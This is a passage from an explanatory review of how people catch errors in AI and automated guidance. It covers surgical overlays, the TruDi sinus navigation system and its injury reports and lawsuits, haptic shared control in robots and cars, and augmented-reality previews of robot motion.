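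The overlay may affect experts differently from other surgeons. Fifty-three of the surgeons held a Japanese certificate of skill in keyhole surgery. Of these, 19 of the 27 who saw the overlay recognised the pancreas injury (70.4%), compared with 22 of the 26 who did not see it (84.6%), but the difference was not significant (p = 0.21). Among the uncertified surgeons, the overlay raised recognition from 63.3% to 81.3% (p = 0.048). A test of whether the overlay's effect differed between the two groups gave p = 0.035. Ryu and colleagues suggest that overlays may distract experienced surgeons or disrupt how they search an image, but call this speculative.

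There are good reasons to doubt that the overlay harmed performance on the pancreas clip. The researchers tested each of the three injury clips separately without correcting for multiple comparisons. A common correction would lower the significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.017. Certified surgeons did slightly better with the overlay in both ureter clips, though not significantly so. Four more correct answers about the pancreas in the overlay group would have eliminated the apparent harm.

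One of the study's authors works for Anaut, the company behind EUREKA, and Ryu has previously received research funding from it. Anaut did not fund this study, and its employee took no part in the statistical analysis.

A hospital choosing an overlay system would need to know how much it helps when it is right, how often it is wrong, and how many of its errors surgeons catch. Ryu and colleagues measured how much one system helped on three injuries when it was right, and Morais and colleagues measured how many errors surgeons caught from a system that did not exist. The hospital could not safely combine the two results, because people may respond differently to an overlay that colours an organ than to one that proposes a cut.

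### A display for an instrument the surgeon cannot see

The surgeons in both experiments could see the overlay and the anatomy in the same image. In sinus surgery, however, an instrument can pass behind bone or out of the camera's view, and the surgeon may depend on a computer to locate the tip. The TruDi Navigation System is an AI-assisted display used for this purpose. The surgeon holds and moves the instrument, so the system is not a robot.

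According to its 2023 clearance summary, reproduced by Innolitics, TruDi tracks the instrument with a magnetic field. The field induces a current in a sensor at the instrument's tip, and software calculates the tip's position from that current. The software then marks the position with an icon on a CT or MRI scan taken before the operation. To place the icon correctly, it first has to match the scan to the patient's head, which is called *registration*. A tracker on the forehead corrects for later head movements. The accuracy specification is 2 mm, and the average error in simulated use was 1.2 mm.

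In 2021 Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced that it had added machine learning to TruDi. The software can label parts of the anatomy and calculate what Acclarent called "the shortest, valid path between two points" that the surgeon chooses. The path is an AI recommendation, but a surgeon following it relies on the on-screen icon that shows where the instrument is. If the icon is misplaced, the surgeon can follow a correct path on the screen and still move the instrument into the wrong tissue.

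In February 2026, Reuters investigated TruDi in a report carried by Tuoi Tre News, *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026). In the roughly three years TruDi was on the market before the AI was added, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. Since the AI was added, the FDA has received unconfirmed reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events. According to the reports, at least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025.

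Most of the injury reports allege that TruDi misinformed surgeons about where their instruments were inside the patient's head. In one case, fluid from around the brain reportedly leaked from the patient's nose. In another, the surgeon reportedly punctured the base of the skull. Two patients allegedly had strokes after damage to a major artery.

### Why the reports cannot establish cause

Reports rose from eight in three years to at least 100 in about four, a roughly ninefold increase in the yearly rate. But the figures don't include how many operations surgeons performed with TruDi in each period. If surgeons performed nine times as many each year after 2021, reports per operation did not change. People may also have become more willing to file reports after hearing about recalls, lawsuits or the AI itself. The true number of incidents could also be higher than the number of reports, because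 not everyone who could file a report does.

The FDA also cautions that the reports often lack detail, that it removes trade secrets from them, and that it may receive several about the same incident. A surgeon who reports that the icon was in the wrong place may not know whether the cause was the AI, the magnetic tracking, the registration or a faulty instrument. Reuters found at least 1,401 reports between 2021 and October 2025 about devices on the FDA's list of AI products, but only about 115 of them mention problems with software, algorithms or programming.

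TruDi's recalls point to causes other than AI. In March 2019, before the AI was added, Acclarent began recalling three batches of suction instruments because calibration faults made the display show the tip at the wrong angle, according to RecallCheck's *TruDi NAV Suction, TDNS090Z, 90 Degree Tip Angle*. In November 2021, it began recalling another 1,543 suction instruments for incorrect calibration. The notice, reproduced in RegDataLab's *Z-0415-2022 Class II Ongoing* (2021), warns of possible damage to the carotid artery or the optic nerve if the surgeon doesn't detect the error. Injury to a carotid artery, which carries blood to the brain, can cause a stroke.

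A third recall, in September 2023, concerned the software. One version displayed the tip of a curette, a scraping instrument, in the wrong place. Acclarent told customers to stop using the curette with TruDi until they had installed a newer version. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023) gives the cause as "Software Design Change". It does not mention AI and is too brief to show whether the change involved the machine-learning features. All three faults could produce the kind of error described in the injury reports, and the first two could occur without AI.

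To find out whether AI made TruDi less safe, investigators would need injury rates per operation with the AI features on and off. For individual cases, they would need the software version, the instrument's calibration history and a log of the positions shown on the display. They could then check whether the icon was in the wrong place and, if so, which component caused the error.

### The lawsuits

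Two patients have sued in Texas. Erin Ralph had a sinus operation on June 23, 2022, according to the AI Incident Database's entry on *Erin Ralph*. She alleges that TruDi "misled and misdirected" the surgeon, and that this led to a carotid artery injury, a blood clot and a stroke. Surgeons later removed part of her skull to give her brain room to swell. Donna Fernihough alleges that a carotid artery burst during a similar operation in May 2023, and that she had a stroke the same day. She also claims that Acclarent set a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology before adding it to TruDi.

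Reuters could not verify these allegations, and a court order protects some of the evidence. Acclarent denies them and says it distributed TruDi but did not design or manufacture it. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, says there is "no credible evidence" that TruDi or its AI caused any injury. It says the reports to the FDA show only that surgeons were using TruDi in operations where something went wrong.

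The same surgeon performed both operations, so the cases are not independent evidence about the system. The surgeon had been a paid consultant to Acclarent. A lawyer for the surgeon declined to comment because of patient privacy and the litigation. Ralph's lawyer told a judge that the surgeon's own records showed he "had no idea he was anywhere near the carotid artery". If so, he had lost the most basic level of situation awareness while using a display designed to provide it. It would still be unclear whether the icon was wrong or he misread a correct one.

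Both suits were ongoing in February 2026, and no verdict or settlement appears to have been publicly reported since. *TruDi Navigation System Lawsuits*, a page by Morgan & Morgan, a law firm that represents injured patients, discusses further claims. It is marketing material and adds no evidence about what caused the injuries.

Surgeons cannot assume that the manufacturer will be held liable for bad advice, whatever the courts decide about TruDi. Hashimoto and colleagues write that the surgeon is responsible for the decisions made during an operation, although developers may also be liable for a defective design or a failure to warn. But *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports on research suggesting that doctors who disagree with AI may be more likely to lose a malpractice suit. Surgeons who know this have a reason to accept an overlay even when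 they doubt it.

### What the surgeon can check

A surgeon who accepts an AI's suggestion of a wrong incision when the image is clear may be showing automation bias. The term fits less well when the instrument's tip is behind bone and the display is the main evidence of its position. Even an attentive surgeon who distrusts the machine may have no way to tell that the icon marking the tip is a few millimetres off.

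The surgeon can check the icon's position independently by touching the tip to a landmark in the camera's view and seeing whether the icon moves to the same point on the scan. The feel of the bone can also be a clue. But a check at one place doesn't guarantee accuracy elsewhere. If the registration is correct at the nostril but rotated by 3 degrees, the icon will be about 3.7 mm off at a point 7 cm deeper (70 mm × tan 3°), which is nearly twice the accuracy specification. The check also can't reveal an error that starts later, for example if the tracker slips on the forehead.

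Acclarent's safety information, reprinted by Hearing Review, warns surgeons that inaccurate navigation could injure the eye sockets or the central nervous system. A surgeon who has read it still has to find out, during each operation, whether the icon is wrong. Additional graphics might not help, because a suggested path or a warning near an artery would depend on the same calculated position and could be wrong in the same way.

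The tests for the 2023 clearance compared TruDi's positions with those of a highly accurate robot and measured TruDi's accuracy in a simulated procedure. They also covered usability and error handling, but the summary describes no test of whether surgeons notice a misplaced icon. The application included no clinical data. STITCHES recommends testing AI guidance tools for automation bias before clinical use. For a navigation display, researchers could shift the icon by a few millimetres during a practice operation on a model head and record how far the instrument travels before the surgeon stops to check.

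## Advice felt as force in the operator's hand

A surgeon who doubts a visual overlay can keep the instrument still. Force guidance gives the operator less chance to act on doubt, because the control starts pushing before the operator has decided anything, and a relaxed hand moves with it.

This arrangement is usually called *haptic shared control*. The computer reads the position of a handle or steering wheel, calculates a preferred path, and drives a motor that pushes the control towards it. The operator yields or resists, and the control's resulting position becomes the command to the robot or vehicle. The cycle repeats many times a second.

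*Shared control versus traded control in driving* (De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) uses "shared control" only for cases where a person and a machine perform the same task at the same time and either could, under the right conditions, do it alone. A warning is not shared control, because the person still has to decide and act.

### How a guide moves the hand

The simplest guide acts like a spring stretched between the control and the preferred path:

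F = K(x_ref − x)

F is the force in newtons, K is the stiffness of the guide in newtons per metre, x_ref is the preferred position and x is the actual one. *Enabling human–robot teaming through haptic feedback* (Jafari, Zafar and Sanfilippo, 2026) uses the same relation as its basic model. Real guides usually add damping and limit the force.

Suppose a guide with a stiffness of 200 N/m aims 2 cm to the right of the correct target. It pushes with 200 × 0.02 = 4 N on a hand held exactly at the target, which is about the weight of a 400-gram object. But few people hold their hand perfectly still against a push. If the arm acts as a spring of 300 N/m centred on the correct target, the hand settles where the two forces balance:

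200 × (0.02 − x) = 300 × x, so x = 0.008 m

The hand ends up 0.8 cm off, which is 40% of the guide's error. In general, this share is K_guide / (K_guide + K_arm).

The guide's *authority* is the ratio of its stiffness to the arm's, here 200/300 or about 0.67. Some researchers use the word for the stiffness of the guide alone, but the same guide has more authority over a relaxed arm than over a tense one. If the operator's attention wanders and the arm's stiffness drops to 100 N/m, the ratio rises to 2 and the hand settles 1.3 cm off. The operator has then followed more of the bad advice without choosing to. The formula for team error misses this effect because it counts each recommendation as either accepted or rejected.

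A guide also corrects the operator's mistakes. If the guide is right and the operator aims 2 cm off, the same 200 N/m guide moves the hand 0.8 cm back towards the target. A stiffer guide would correct more of the operator's errors but also pass on more of its own. If the two make independent errors, and harm grows with the square of the final error, the best authority is the square of the operator's typical error divided by the square of the guide's. If the operator is typically off by 1 cm and the guide by 0.5 cm, the best authority is 4. This guide helps on average, but on the rare occasions when it aims 2 cm off, it pulls the hand 1.6 cm off course unless the operator notices and stiffens the arm.

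### Guidance that points to the wrong place

Van Oosterhout, Wildenbeest and colleagues (2015) write in *Haptic Shared Control in Tele-Manipulation* that most experiments on haptic guidance have used guides that were always right. They were interested in remote maintenance of ITER, an experimental fusion reactor, where the equipment for removing a nine-tonne segment can bend 80 mm away from its computer model. Even models that update in real time can be about 5 mm off.

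Fourteen people used a force-feedback handle to make a simulated robot arm push the tip of a welding tool 14 cm into a tube, with 0.1 mm of clearance, and then turn it. They did this without guidance, with an accurate guide, and with guides that aimed 7.5 or 17.5 mm too high or too low. The accurate and inaccurate guides came in random order, and participants knew that the guidance could be wrong. They saw the scene only from above, which hid the vertical error, so they had to detect it by feel. During the insertion, the guide had a stiffness of 300 N/m, so a guide that was off by 17.5 mm pushed a tool held at the right height with a force of about 5.3 N.

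The handle also conveyed the forces of contact between the tool and the tube. The researchers tested high-quality and low-quality versions of this contact feedback. The table gives the sum of their average times for the four stages of the task.

| Guide | Seconds, high-quality feedback | Seconds, low-quality feedback |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8 | 17.7 |
| Accurate | 10.9 | 13.2 |
| 7.5 mm too high | 11.8 | 12.5 |
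| 7.5 mm too low | 13.8 | 15.4 |
| 17.5 mm too high | 14.2 | 17.2 |
| 17.5 mm too low | 19.6 | 23.1 |

Every error except the small upward one slowed people significantly compared with accurate guidance (p = 0.002 or less). Only the large downward error made people slower than having no guide, though the researchers did not test that comparison statistically.

The errors did not significantly change how long people took to move the tool through open space or line it up with the tube. Almost all the extra time came from the insertion, where the guide's push jammed the tool. With the worst error, this stage took over 10 seconds instead of 3. Van Oosterhout and colleagues describe the insertion results for this error as a degradation of 340–438%, but those figures are ratios to the results with accurate guidance, so the increase in time was about 240%.

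The researchers expected high-quality contact feedback to help people detect and cope with a misplaced guide, but found no evidence that it did (p = 0.54). They suggest that people could not separate the push of the guide from the push of the tube, because the hand feels only the combined force. Participants seemed confused when the tool jammed. With low-quality feedback and the worst error, they could not always tell whether the tool was in the tube or underneath it. A sample of 14 people could have missed a modest benefit, but the result is a reason not to assume that operators will feel when a guide is wrong.

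In a pilot study, several operators let the handle sink slightly below the guide's path, so that the guide carried about half the weight of their arm. They were physically relying on the guide and may not have known it. The researchers then added an upward force of up to 9 N to support the arm, which they suspect contributed to the jamming when the guide aimed too high.

The experiment measured time and effort, but not whether operators noticed the error. A slow insertion could mean that the operator followed the guide into a jam or recognised the error and was fighting the guide. Asking operators after each attempt which way the guide had been off would have helped distinguish the two.

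### When the guidance stops

A guide can also fail by ceasing to apply force. De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink studied this in a driving simulator several years before their debate article. Thirty-two people drove at a fixed 100 km/h along an empty single-lane road, pressing a button whenever a red square appeared. Each person drove five times, once without guidance and once with each of four guides, all of which predicted the car's position one second ahead.

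The continuous guide always steered towards the centre of the lane, and a strong version used twice the gain. The *bandwidth* guide steered only when the car's predicted position was more than 0.5 m from the centre. Another version, once triggered, kept steering until the car was within 0.1 m of the centre. Towards the end of each guided drive, the guide shut down without warning 1.5 seconds before a curve. The researchers had told participants that a shutdown was possible.

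| Averages | No guide | Bandwidth | Bandwidth, steering back to centre | Continuous | Strong continuous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from lane centre before the shutdown (m) | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| Greatest distance on a similar curve, guide on (m) | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| Greatest distance after the shutdown (m) | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| Self-reported workload (%) | 35 | 33 | 30 | 28 | 24 |

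The strong continuous guide kept cars closest to the centre while it worked. When it shut down, its drivers strayed the furthest, significantly further than drivers who had used no guide or either bandwidth guide, but they recovered quickly.

The researchers thought the danger was limited. After losing the strong guide, drivers were on average still 3.7 seconds from crossing a lane marking at their closest, while unguided drivers had come within about 2.4 seconds earlier in the drive. But the first figure is the worst moment in 14 seconds, and the second is the worst in six and a half minutes, which allows more chances for a close call. On the same curve, drivers who had used no guide kept a margin of 5.2 seconds.

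The bandwidth guides produced no identifiable aftereffects, because drivers did nearly all the steering themselves. But most drivers did not notice when these guides shut down. The simpler one had been needed only 2.8% of the time, so its absence felt normal. Drivers who lost a continuous guide usually reported afterwards that they had noticed. A bandwidth guide may therefore need a separate signal to show it is still working.

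Robot operators may well show similar aftereffects, since they too would get used to a steady push and could misjudge their first movements without it. The size of the effect is unlikely to carry over. A car at 100 km/h keeps moving towards the edge of the road, whereas an operator can often stop a robot arm and think. Drivers also had half a metre of harmless space on either side of the centre. A bandwidth guide could suit a robot arm moving through open space, but inside a tube with 0.1 mm of clearance there would be almost no positions where it could apply no force. Because the driving guides stopped instead of steering the wrong way, the experiment can't show how people respond to bad guidance.

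### Does shared force keep people engaged?

The alternative to shared control is *traded control*, in which the machine steers while the person supervises and takes over when necessary. De Winter and colleagues debated the two approaches in lectures for ten years before they published their arguments. Abbink defended shared control, de Winter defended traded control, and Petermeijer looked for common ground.

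Abbink argues that a driver who constantly feels the guide stays involved, learns its limits and can correct it without switching it off, and that the driver and the guide together do better than either alone. The simulator results support the second claim for the ordinary continuous guide. Cars averaged 0.16 m from the centre when the driver and the guide worked together, 0.23 m with the driver alone, and would have averaged 0.29 m if the driver had let go. With the strong guide, they averaged 0.14 m with the driver's help and would have averaged 0.16 m without it. Because the driver added little, letting go was fairly reasonable. Some drivers nearly did, while others fought the wheel.

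Abbink's main evidence for engagement is an experiment by Flemisch and colleagues (2008), in which a sensor failed silently just before a curve. Drivers who shared control stayed in their lane, while everyone who had left the steering to automation ran off the road. This shows that shared control can help drivers recover faster than full automation does, but not that they were paying more attention, since having both hands on a moving wheel may have been enough. Petermeijer similarly notes that there is little evidence for the engagement claim and that a driver could be physically engaged but mentally distracted.

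De Winter replies that shared control also creates reliance, and the drift after the strong guide shut down supports this. The experiment that found this drift used a different baseline from the one Flemisch and colleagues used, which may explain why the two results seem to conflict. People who share control appear better prepared for a failure than people who have handed control over, but worse prepared than people who have been steering unaided. The first comparison matters to a designer choosing between a guide and full automation, and the second matters to one deciding whether to add a guide to a manual robot.

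People may also use up the safety margin that guidance gives them. In *Does haptic steering guidance instigate speeding?*, drivers averaged 7 km/h faster with continuous guidance than without it. They did not drive significantly faster with bandwidth guidance, or with continuous guidance that faded at high speed, so the speeding depends on how the guidance is designed. De Winter also warns of lost skill, and considers it speculative to claim that shared control erodes skill less than traded control does.

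His other objection is that the driver and the guidance system can conflict. In a test-track study that Petermeijer describes, the system steered a car close past a parked one. With traded control, drivers took over, which switched the automation off. With shared control, which they preferred, drivers had to push against the wheel to correct the path. Pushing back let them refuse one piece of advice and keep the rest of the help.

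De Winter uses a simulator experiment on emergency steering by Bhardwaj and colleagues, in which the automation steered either around a pedestrian or, to imitate a fault, into oncoming traffic. De Winter calculates that if the automation were right 99% of the time, 1,000 emergencies would lead to 10 collisions with automation alone, 55 with strong shared guidance and 228 with weak shared guidance. The last figure implies that drivers with weak guidance collided in at least 22% of cases even when the guidance was right. Resisting good advice, or following it too slowly, would then cause far more harm than bad advice.

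However, the 99% figure is an assumption, and the drivers had almost no time to think. In the automation-only version, the steering wheel was disconnected, so the drivers could not intervene. The closest equivalent for a robot is an automatic emergency stop, which is not a recommendation. The experiment is good evidence for leaving split-second reactions to machines, but we can infer little from it about operators who have several seconds to judge whether a push makes sense.

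The article concludes that traded control suits simple environments and shared control suits moderately complex ones, though its graph of this relationship is hypothetical. It also bases the choice on the time available, because people make fewer mistakes when they have longer to take over. Many robots can stop safely and wait for a decision, which weakens the case for shared force on a factory line. The case is stronger for a remote tool already in contact with something, because stopping does not free a jammed tool and the operator has to guide it out by feel.

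### Vibrations that announce a path

Touch can also carry information without moving the hand. Grushko, Vysocký and colleagues (2021), in *Intuitive Spatial Tactile Feedback for Better Awareness about Robot Trajectory*, describe a hand-worn device with six small vibrating elements. When a nearby robot plans a movement, the device vibrates on the side closest to the robot's future path. A worker bent over a gearbox could learn, without looking up, that the arm is about to pass on the left.

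*Improved Mutual Understanding for Human-Robot Collaboration* reports an experiment with an earlier version, in which people recognised the robot's goal sooner when they wore the devices. Their completion times also varied little, unlike those of people who relied on visual feedback. The researchers think this may mean that awareness no longer depended on the shape of the robot's movement, but they call the results inconclusive.

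Like a guiding force, vibration leaves the eyes free for the work, but it has two advantages. It can't pull a relaxed hand towards the wrong place, and it signals what the robot is about to do, which supports the projection level of situation awareness. However, the signal comes from the robot's plan. If the planner has missed a person's other arm, the device will accurately signal a dangerous path, and the worker has to recognise the danger. Recognising the robot's goal sooner should help, but a worker who knows the goal may still not notice that the plan is bad.

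A worker who feels no signal can't tell from that alone whether no movement is planned nearby or the device has lost its connection. An unmarked corner in augmented-reality glasses is ambiguous in the same way. A faint, regular pulse while the haptic device is working could resolve the ambiguity, provided that workers don't learn to ignore it.

### Whose movement was it?

Guidance may also change how much operators feel they caused a result. *Automation Technology and Sense of Control* (Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues, 2012) measured this feeling indirectly through *intentional binding*, in which people perceive a voluntary action and its result as closer together in time than they really are. A stronger effect is thought to mean that people feel a stronger link between the two.

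The review *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation* describes a flight simulator task in which participants had to change an aircraft's course when an alarm warned of a conflict. The procedure was to choose a heading, set it with a scroll wheel and press a button to engage it. Participants then estimated the time between the button press and a signal that the manoeuvre had succeeded. The researchers automated the procedure to four different degrees. As automation increased, participants' estimates grew longer, which indicates weaker binding. The binding measures were also related to people's direct judgements of how much control they had.

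Part of this result may arise because people who had less to do had more attention left for judging time, and so gave longer estimates. The link with direct judgements makes it unlikely that this explains the whole result. According to a later study, *The reliability of assistance systems modulates the sense of control*, the reliability of the assistance also affects how much control operators feel they have.

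Engaging a heading with a button resembles accepting an on-screen recommendation more than it resembles steering against a spring. With force guidance, operators might keep more of the feeling that an action is their own, because their muscles move the handle throughout. They might also take credit or blame for a path that the computer chose. A stiff guide might instead make them feel pushed. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?*, a review, cites experiments in which people felt less that their actions were their own when someone ordered them to act or when they had fewer options. A guide with high authority likewise leaves operators few practical options.

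This matters for awareness of consequences because, if Schwartz's findings on responsibility carry over to robots, an operator who doesn't feel they caused a movement may be less inclined to ask whom it could hurt. *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions*, an earlier review, describes the balance between assistance and sense of agency as especially important where the person supervising a system is held responsible for its failures. A weak feeling of control can also be accurate. At an authority of 4, the guide determines 80% of the hand's final position, and telling the operator to feel more responsible would not change that.

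### Guides that change their own strength

Jafari and colleagues reviewed 63 sources on touch and force in human–robot interaction, most of which examined whether such feedback works, and graded the evidence for six general claims. They reported strong evidence that force sensing and compliant control make shared workspaces safer, and moderate evidence that force feedback improves performance in some remote-control tasks. They called the claim that force can communicate a robot's intent and confidence "emerging", and the claim that AI-adapted cues will work safely across different tasks "speculative". None of the six claims is about whether operators catch wrong guidance.

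The most widely cited figure for performance comes from an older meta-analysis by Nitsch and Färber, which pooled 32 studies with 712 participants. Feedback through touch improved performance by almost one standard deviation (Hedges' g = 0.96, 95% confidence interval 0.71 to 1.21), but results varied widely between studies. The average benefit was larger in virtual set-ups (1.11) than in real ones (0.74), which is a reason for caution about simulator results. The analysis covers force and touch feedback in general, including the feel of contact with objects, so it is not evidence that AI guidance improves performance by the same amount.

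Jafari and colleagues list several unsolved problems with guides that AI adjusts during the task. Cues may become coercive or encourage over-reliance, operators may lose track of which mode the system is in, and a guide that changes its strength may feel inconsistent. Their model of shared autonomy shows how the software can take over more of the control:

u = (1 − γ)u_h + γu_r

Here, u_h is the operator's command, u_r is the robot's, and u is what the robot executes. The weight γ runs from 0, where the operator has full control, to 1, where the robot does. It plays the same role as the share of the guide's error that reaches the hand. A designer can let γ rise with the software's confidence, which works well if the confidence is justified. But if the software picks the wrong tube with high confidence, γ rises and the operator loses influence when it is most needed. If the software blends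 the commands without moving the handle, the operator may not feel the change.

A guide is also harder to interpret when its stiffness changes. With a fixed stiffness of 200 N/m, a push of 4 N always means that the hand is 2 cm from the preferred path, and an operator can learn this with practice. If the software can raise the stiffness to 400 N/m, the same push may mean that the hand is only 1 cm away. When the push gets stronger, the operator can't tell from the force alone whether the distance from the path has grown or the stiffness has increased.

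Graphics could supply the missing information. Van den Berg, Hofland and colleagues (2024), in *Augmenting visual feedback with visualized interaction forces in haptic-assisted virtual-reality teleoperation*, asked people to use a simulated robot arm to scoop solid waste from a bath of molten zinc. Through one handle, operators could feel collisions, a pull towards the waste bin, a push away from dangerous areas and an upward push from the bath. Adding graphics that showed the source, strength and direction of each force significantly reduced the peak force of collisions. The graphics did not show how confident the software was, but an operator who can see that a push comes from the guide and not the wall of a tube at least knows which of the two to question.

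## Showing what the robot will do before it moves

In a motion preview, the headset draws the robot's planned movement in the workspace while the real arm stands still, and the arm moves only after the operator approves. The operator can therefore judge the path before anything moves, whereas a force guide starts moving the operator's hand before they have judged it. At the gearbox bench, instead of the words "fit the left housing next", the headset would show a transparent arm swinging past the worker's elbow and stopping above a fixture.

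*ERUPT* (Ngui, McBeth and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source toolkit that lets an operator preview a robot's path in a headset. The operator drags a virtual robot to a starting pose and a goal pose, chooses a planning algorithm and sends a request to MoveIt, a common program for planning arm movements. If MoveIt finds a path that avoids every object in its model of the scene, the virtual robot moves along it, and the operator can see how close it comes to each object. An operator who dislikes the path can change the goal, try another algorithm or move a virtual obstacle, which also updates MoveIt's model. The operator then presses a button to send the path to the real robot.

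A preview lets the operator see the planned movement instead of judging an abstract proposal. It belongs to the third level of the transparency model from the convoy research, which covers what the agent expects to happen. In augmented reality, the operator can also check the plan against the real workspace, which they can see for themselves. If someone has just put down a toolbox that is missing from MoveIt's model, the planned path may run through it, and the wearer can see the virtual arm pass through the real toolbox. In virtual reality, the wearer usually sees only the modelled objects, so they would not see the toolbox.

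The robot's movement as drawn in the headset can be slightly wrong. A planner describes a movement as a list of joint angles and times, and the headset software fills in the gaps. In *ROS2MR*, Berrezueta-Guzman, Khalil and colleagues (2026) found that their converter reproduced the angles almost perfectly when the list also gave each joint's speed. With widely spaced points and no speeds, the typical error rose to 0.85 degrees. On an arm with a reach of 850 mm, that error at the base joint would put the drawn hand about 13 mm from where the real one would go. The drawn speed could also be wrong even when the positions nearly matched.

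### What the drawing leaves out

A preview of a closing gripper doesn't show whether it will hold a bracket gently or crush it. *SHRIMP* (2026) describes an interface that partly addresses this problem with a physics simulation of a two-armed robot. Users can see whether a bowl dropped at the edge of a bin lands inside or falls off the side, and can edit the plan before the real robot runs it. The predictions are only as accurate as the simulated weights and friction.

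The drawn path also looks the same whether the vision model's confidence in the bracket's position was 99% or 60%. A preview typically shows the robot's planned motion alongside people's current positions. A colleague who is three metres away when the operator approves the plan may be standing at the fixture when the arm arrives.

Some of this information could go into the display. In *Indicating Robot Vision Capabilities with Augmented Reality*, Wang, Phatak and colleagues (2025) had 41 people do an assembly task to test graphics that mark how far a robot can see to either side. Participants were most accurate when the graphics marked the limits directly in the task space, though these graphics took longer to interpret. A worker who knows the robot can't see a corner has a reason to check it before approving a plan.

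However, each addition takes up space. *ReachVox* (2025) tested a trail of semi-transparent robot poses in a pilot study with six people. The trail helped participants judge where it was safe to put things, but it cluttered the scene and hid parts of the work area, so the researchers left it out of their main study.

### Can people spot a collision in advance?

In *Communicating Robot Arm Motion Intent Through Mixed Reality Head-mounted Displays*, Rosen, Whitney and colleagues (2017) asked 32 people to judge whether 14 arm movements would hit blocks on a table. Each participant used three set-ups. In the first, a headset drew the arm's future poses over the real blocks, and participants could walk around them. In the second, a monitor showed the same poses with a 3D camera scan of the table, which participants turned with a mouse and keyboard. In the third, participants had no display and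 watched the real arm move, pressing a button to stop it if they expected a collision.

| Averages | Headset | Monitor | No display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 76% | 66% | 60% |
| *d′* | 1.79 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| Seconds per judgement | 12.0 | 19.4 | not comparable |
| Workload, from 0 to 100 | 35.4 | 42.3 | 37.1 |
| Felt able to predict collisions, from 1 to 7 | 5.3 | 3.4 | 4.1 |

People were significantly more accurate with the headset than with the monitor (p = 0.001) or with no display (p < 0.001). The monitor was not significantly better than no display, so seeing a plan may help little unless people see it among the real objects. However, camera scans can be noisy, so some of the monitor's disadvantage may come from a poorer picture of the blocks.

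The headset cut the average time per judgement by 38% compared with the monitor. The paper reports a 62% saving, and *EVE* (2024) repeats that figure, but 62% is how much longer people took with the monitor than with the headset.

The comparison with no display is less reliable. Participants always did the trials without a display first and then judged the same 14 movements again, so practice may have improved their later scores. The comparison between the headset and the monitor is fairer because the researchers alternated the order of the two.

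Even with the headset, people misjudged about one movement in four, although they had no other work and knew they were looking for collisions. In a factory, the planner would already have rejected paths that hit objects in its model, so an operator might approve hundreds of safe plans before seeing a bad one. The gauge experiments suggest that people would then check less carefully. Qu and colleagues, whose participants were walking and searching a room, found that graphics marking the robot's path did not reliably improve projection.

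The headset's limits may explain some of the errors. Its field of view was small, and it drew the virtual arm in front of real objects that should have hidden it, which makes it hard to tell whether the arm would pass in front of or behind a block. Some participants also noticed that the virtual arm did not line up perfectly with the real one.

A plan can also become unsafe while the operator is inspecting it. Judgements took 12 seconds on average, and a colleague walking at 1.4 metres per second covers about 17 metres in that time.

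The team later extended the system in *Communicating and controlling robot arm motion intent through mixed-reality head-mounted displays* (2019). According to *EVE*, the robot could plan another path between the same two points, and the user chose the final path. This helps an operator who rejects a bad plan but doesn't know what to do instead.

### Previewing a robot that is already moving

Approving every movement in advance would slow many jobs down. *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that kept the robot running and let the operator take over. The robot arm had learned tasks such as folding a towel from human demonstrations. Every half second, its software predicted the next 1.5 seconds of movement, and a headset showed the prediction as coloured trails for the two tips of the gripper. The robot carried out the first half second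 before a new prediction replaced the rest, so it might not follow the last two thirds of each trail.

An operator who expected an error held down a trigger and steered the arm by hand. The headset kept drawing what the robot would have done, and the operator released the trigger when the drawing looked right. Doing nothing counted as approval, so an operator who looked away for two seconds approved movements they never saw.

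Jiang and colleagues used the corrections to retrain the robot. Success rates with one type of robot software averaged 70.3%, compared with 44.0% for a standard method that used corrections made without the headset. But the two methods also trained the robot differently. The researchers separated these effects in tests with few demonstrations, and their results give the following averages across four tasks:

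| Training method | Corrections made with the preview | Corrections made without it |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the operator's corrections | 40% | 37% |
| Also avoid the movements the operator rejected | 54% | 31% |

The preview made little difference when the robot only copied the corrections. It helped much more when the robot also learned from the rejected movements, which suggests that operators were often right to reject them. This evidence is indirect because the researchers measured how well the robot performed after retraining, not how many upcoming errors the operators noticed or missed. The second method was also fragile, and its success rate fell to between 0% and 20%, depending on the task, when the researchers mixed the two kinds of correction.

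### Workers who manage their own safety

Many cobots slow down or stop when a person comes near. This protects the person but interrupts the work. In an experiment published in the journal *Sustainability* in 2024, a robot arm instead kept its course and speed, and the participants were responsible for keeping their distance.

A headset previewed the arm's path and tinted the view according to the danger. Yellow meant the arm could reach the wearer, orange meant the wearer had entered the space of the current movement, and red meant the arm was very close. A sound also changed with distance. The robot stopped only if someone entered the red zone.

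Sixteen people did the task three times each. They worked on arithmetic at their own table until the robot asked for a numbered document, which they had to find and place where the arm was working. The task took 60 seconds on average, of which they spent 11.5 seconds in the orange zone and 0.3 seconds in the red. Outside the red zone, nobody came closer to the robot than 60 cm. Thirteen of the 16 said they felt safe, though some found the display gave too much information.

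The experiment had no comparison group, so it can't show that the display kept people safe. The arm averaged only 0.25 metres per second, participants lost points for entering the orange or red zones, and an observer held an emergency stop button. Even so, four people entered the red zone, and the robot had to stop itself in 6 of the 48 tasks.

The researchers present their approach as a challenge to the practice of making the robot accountable for the worker's safety. Their results give a reason to keep the automatic stop, because without it a distracted worker would have to notice every colour change in time. The participants reasonably felt safe, but that feeling may have come as much from the slow arm and the automatic stop as from their own control.

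### Feeling in control while errors rise

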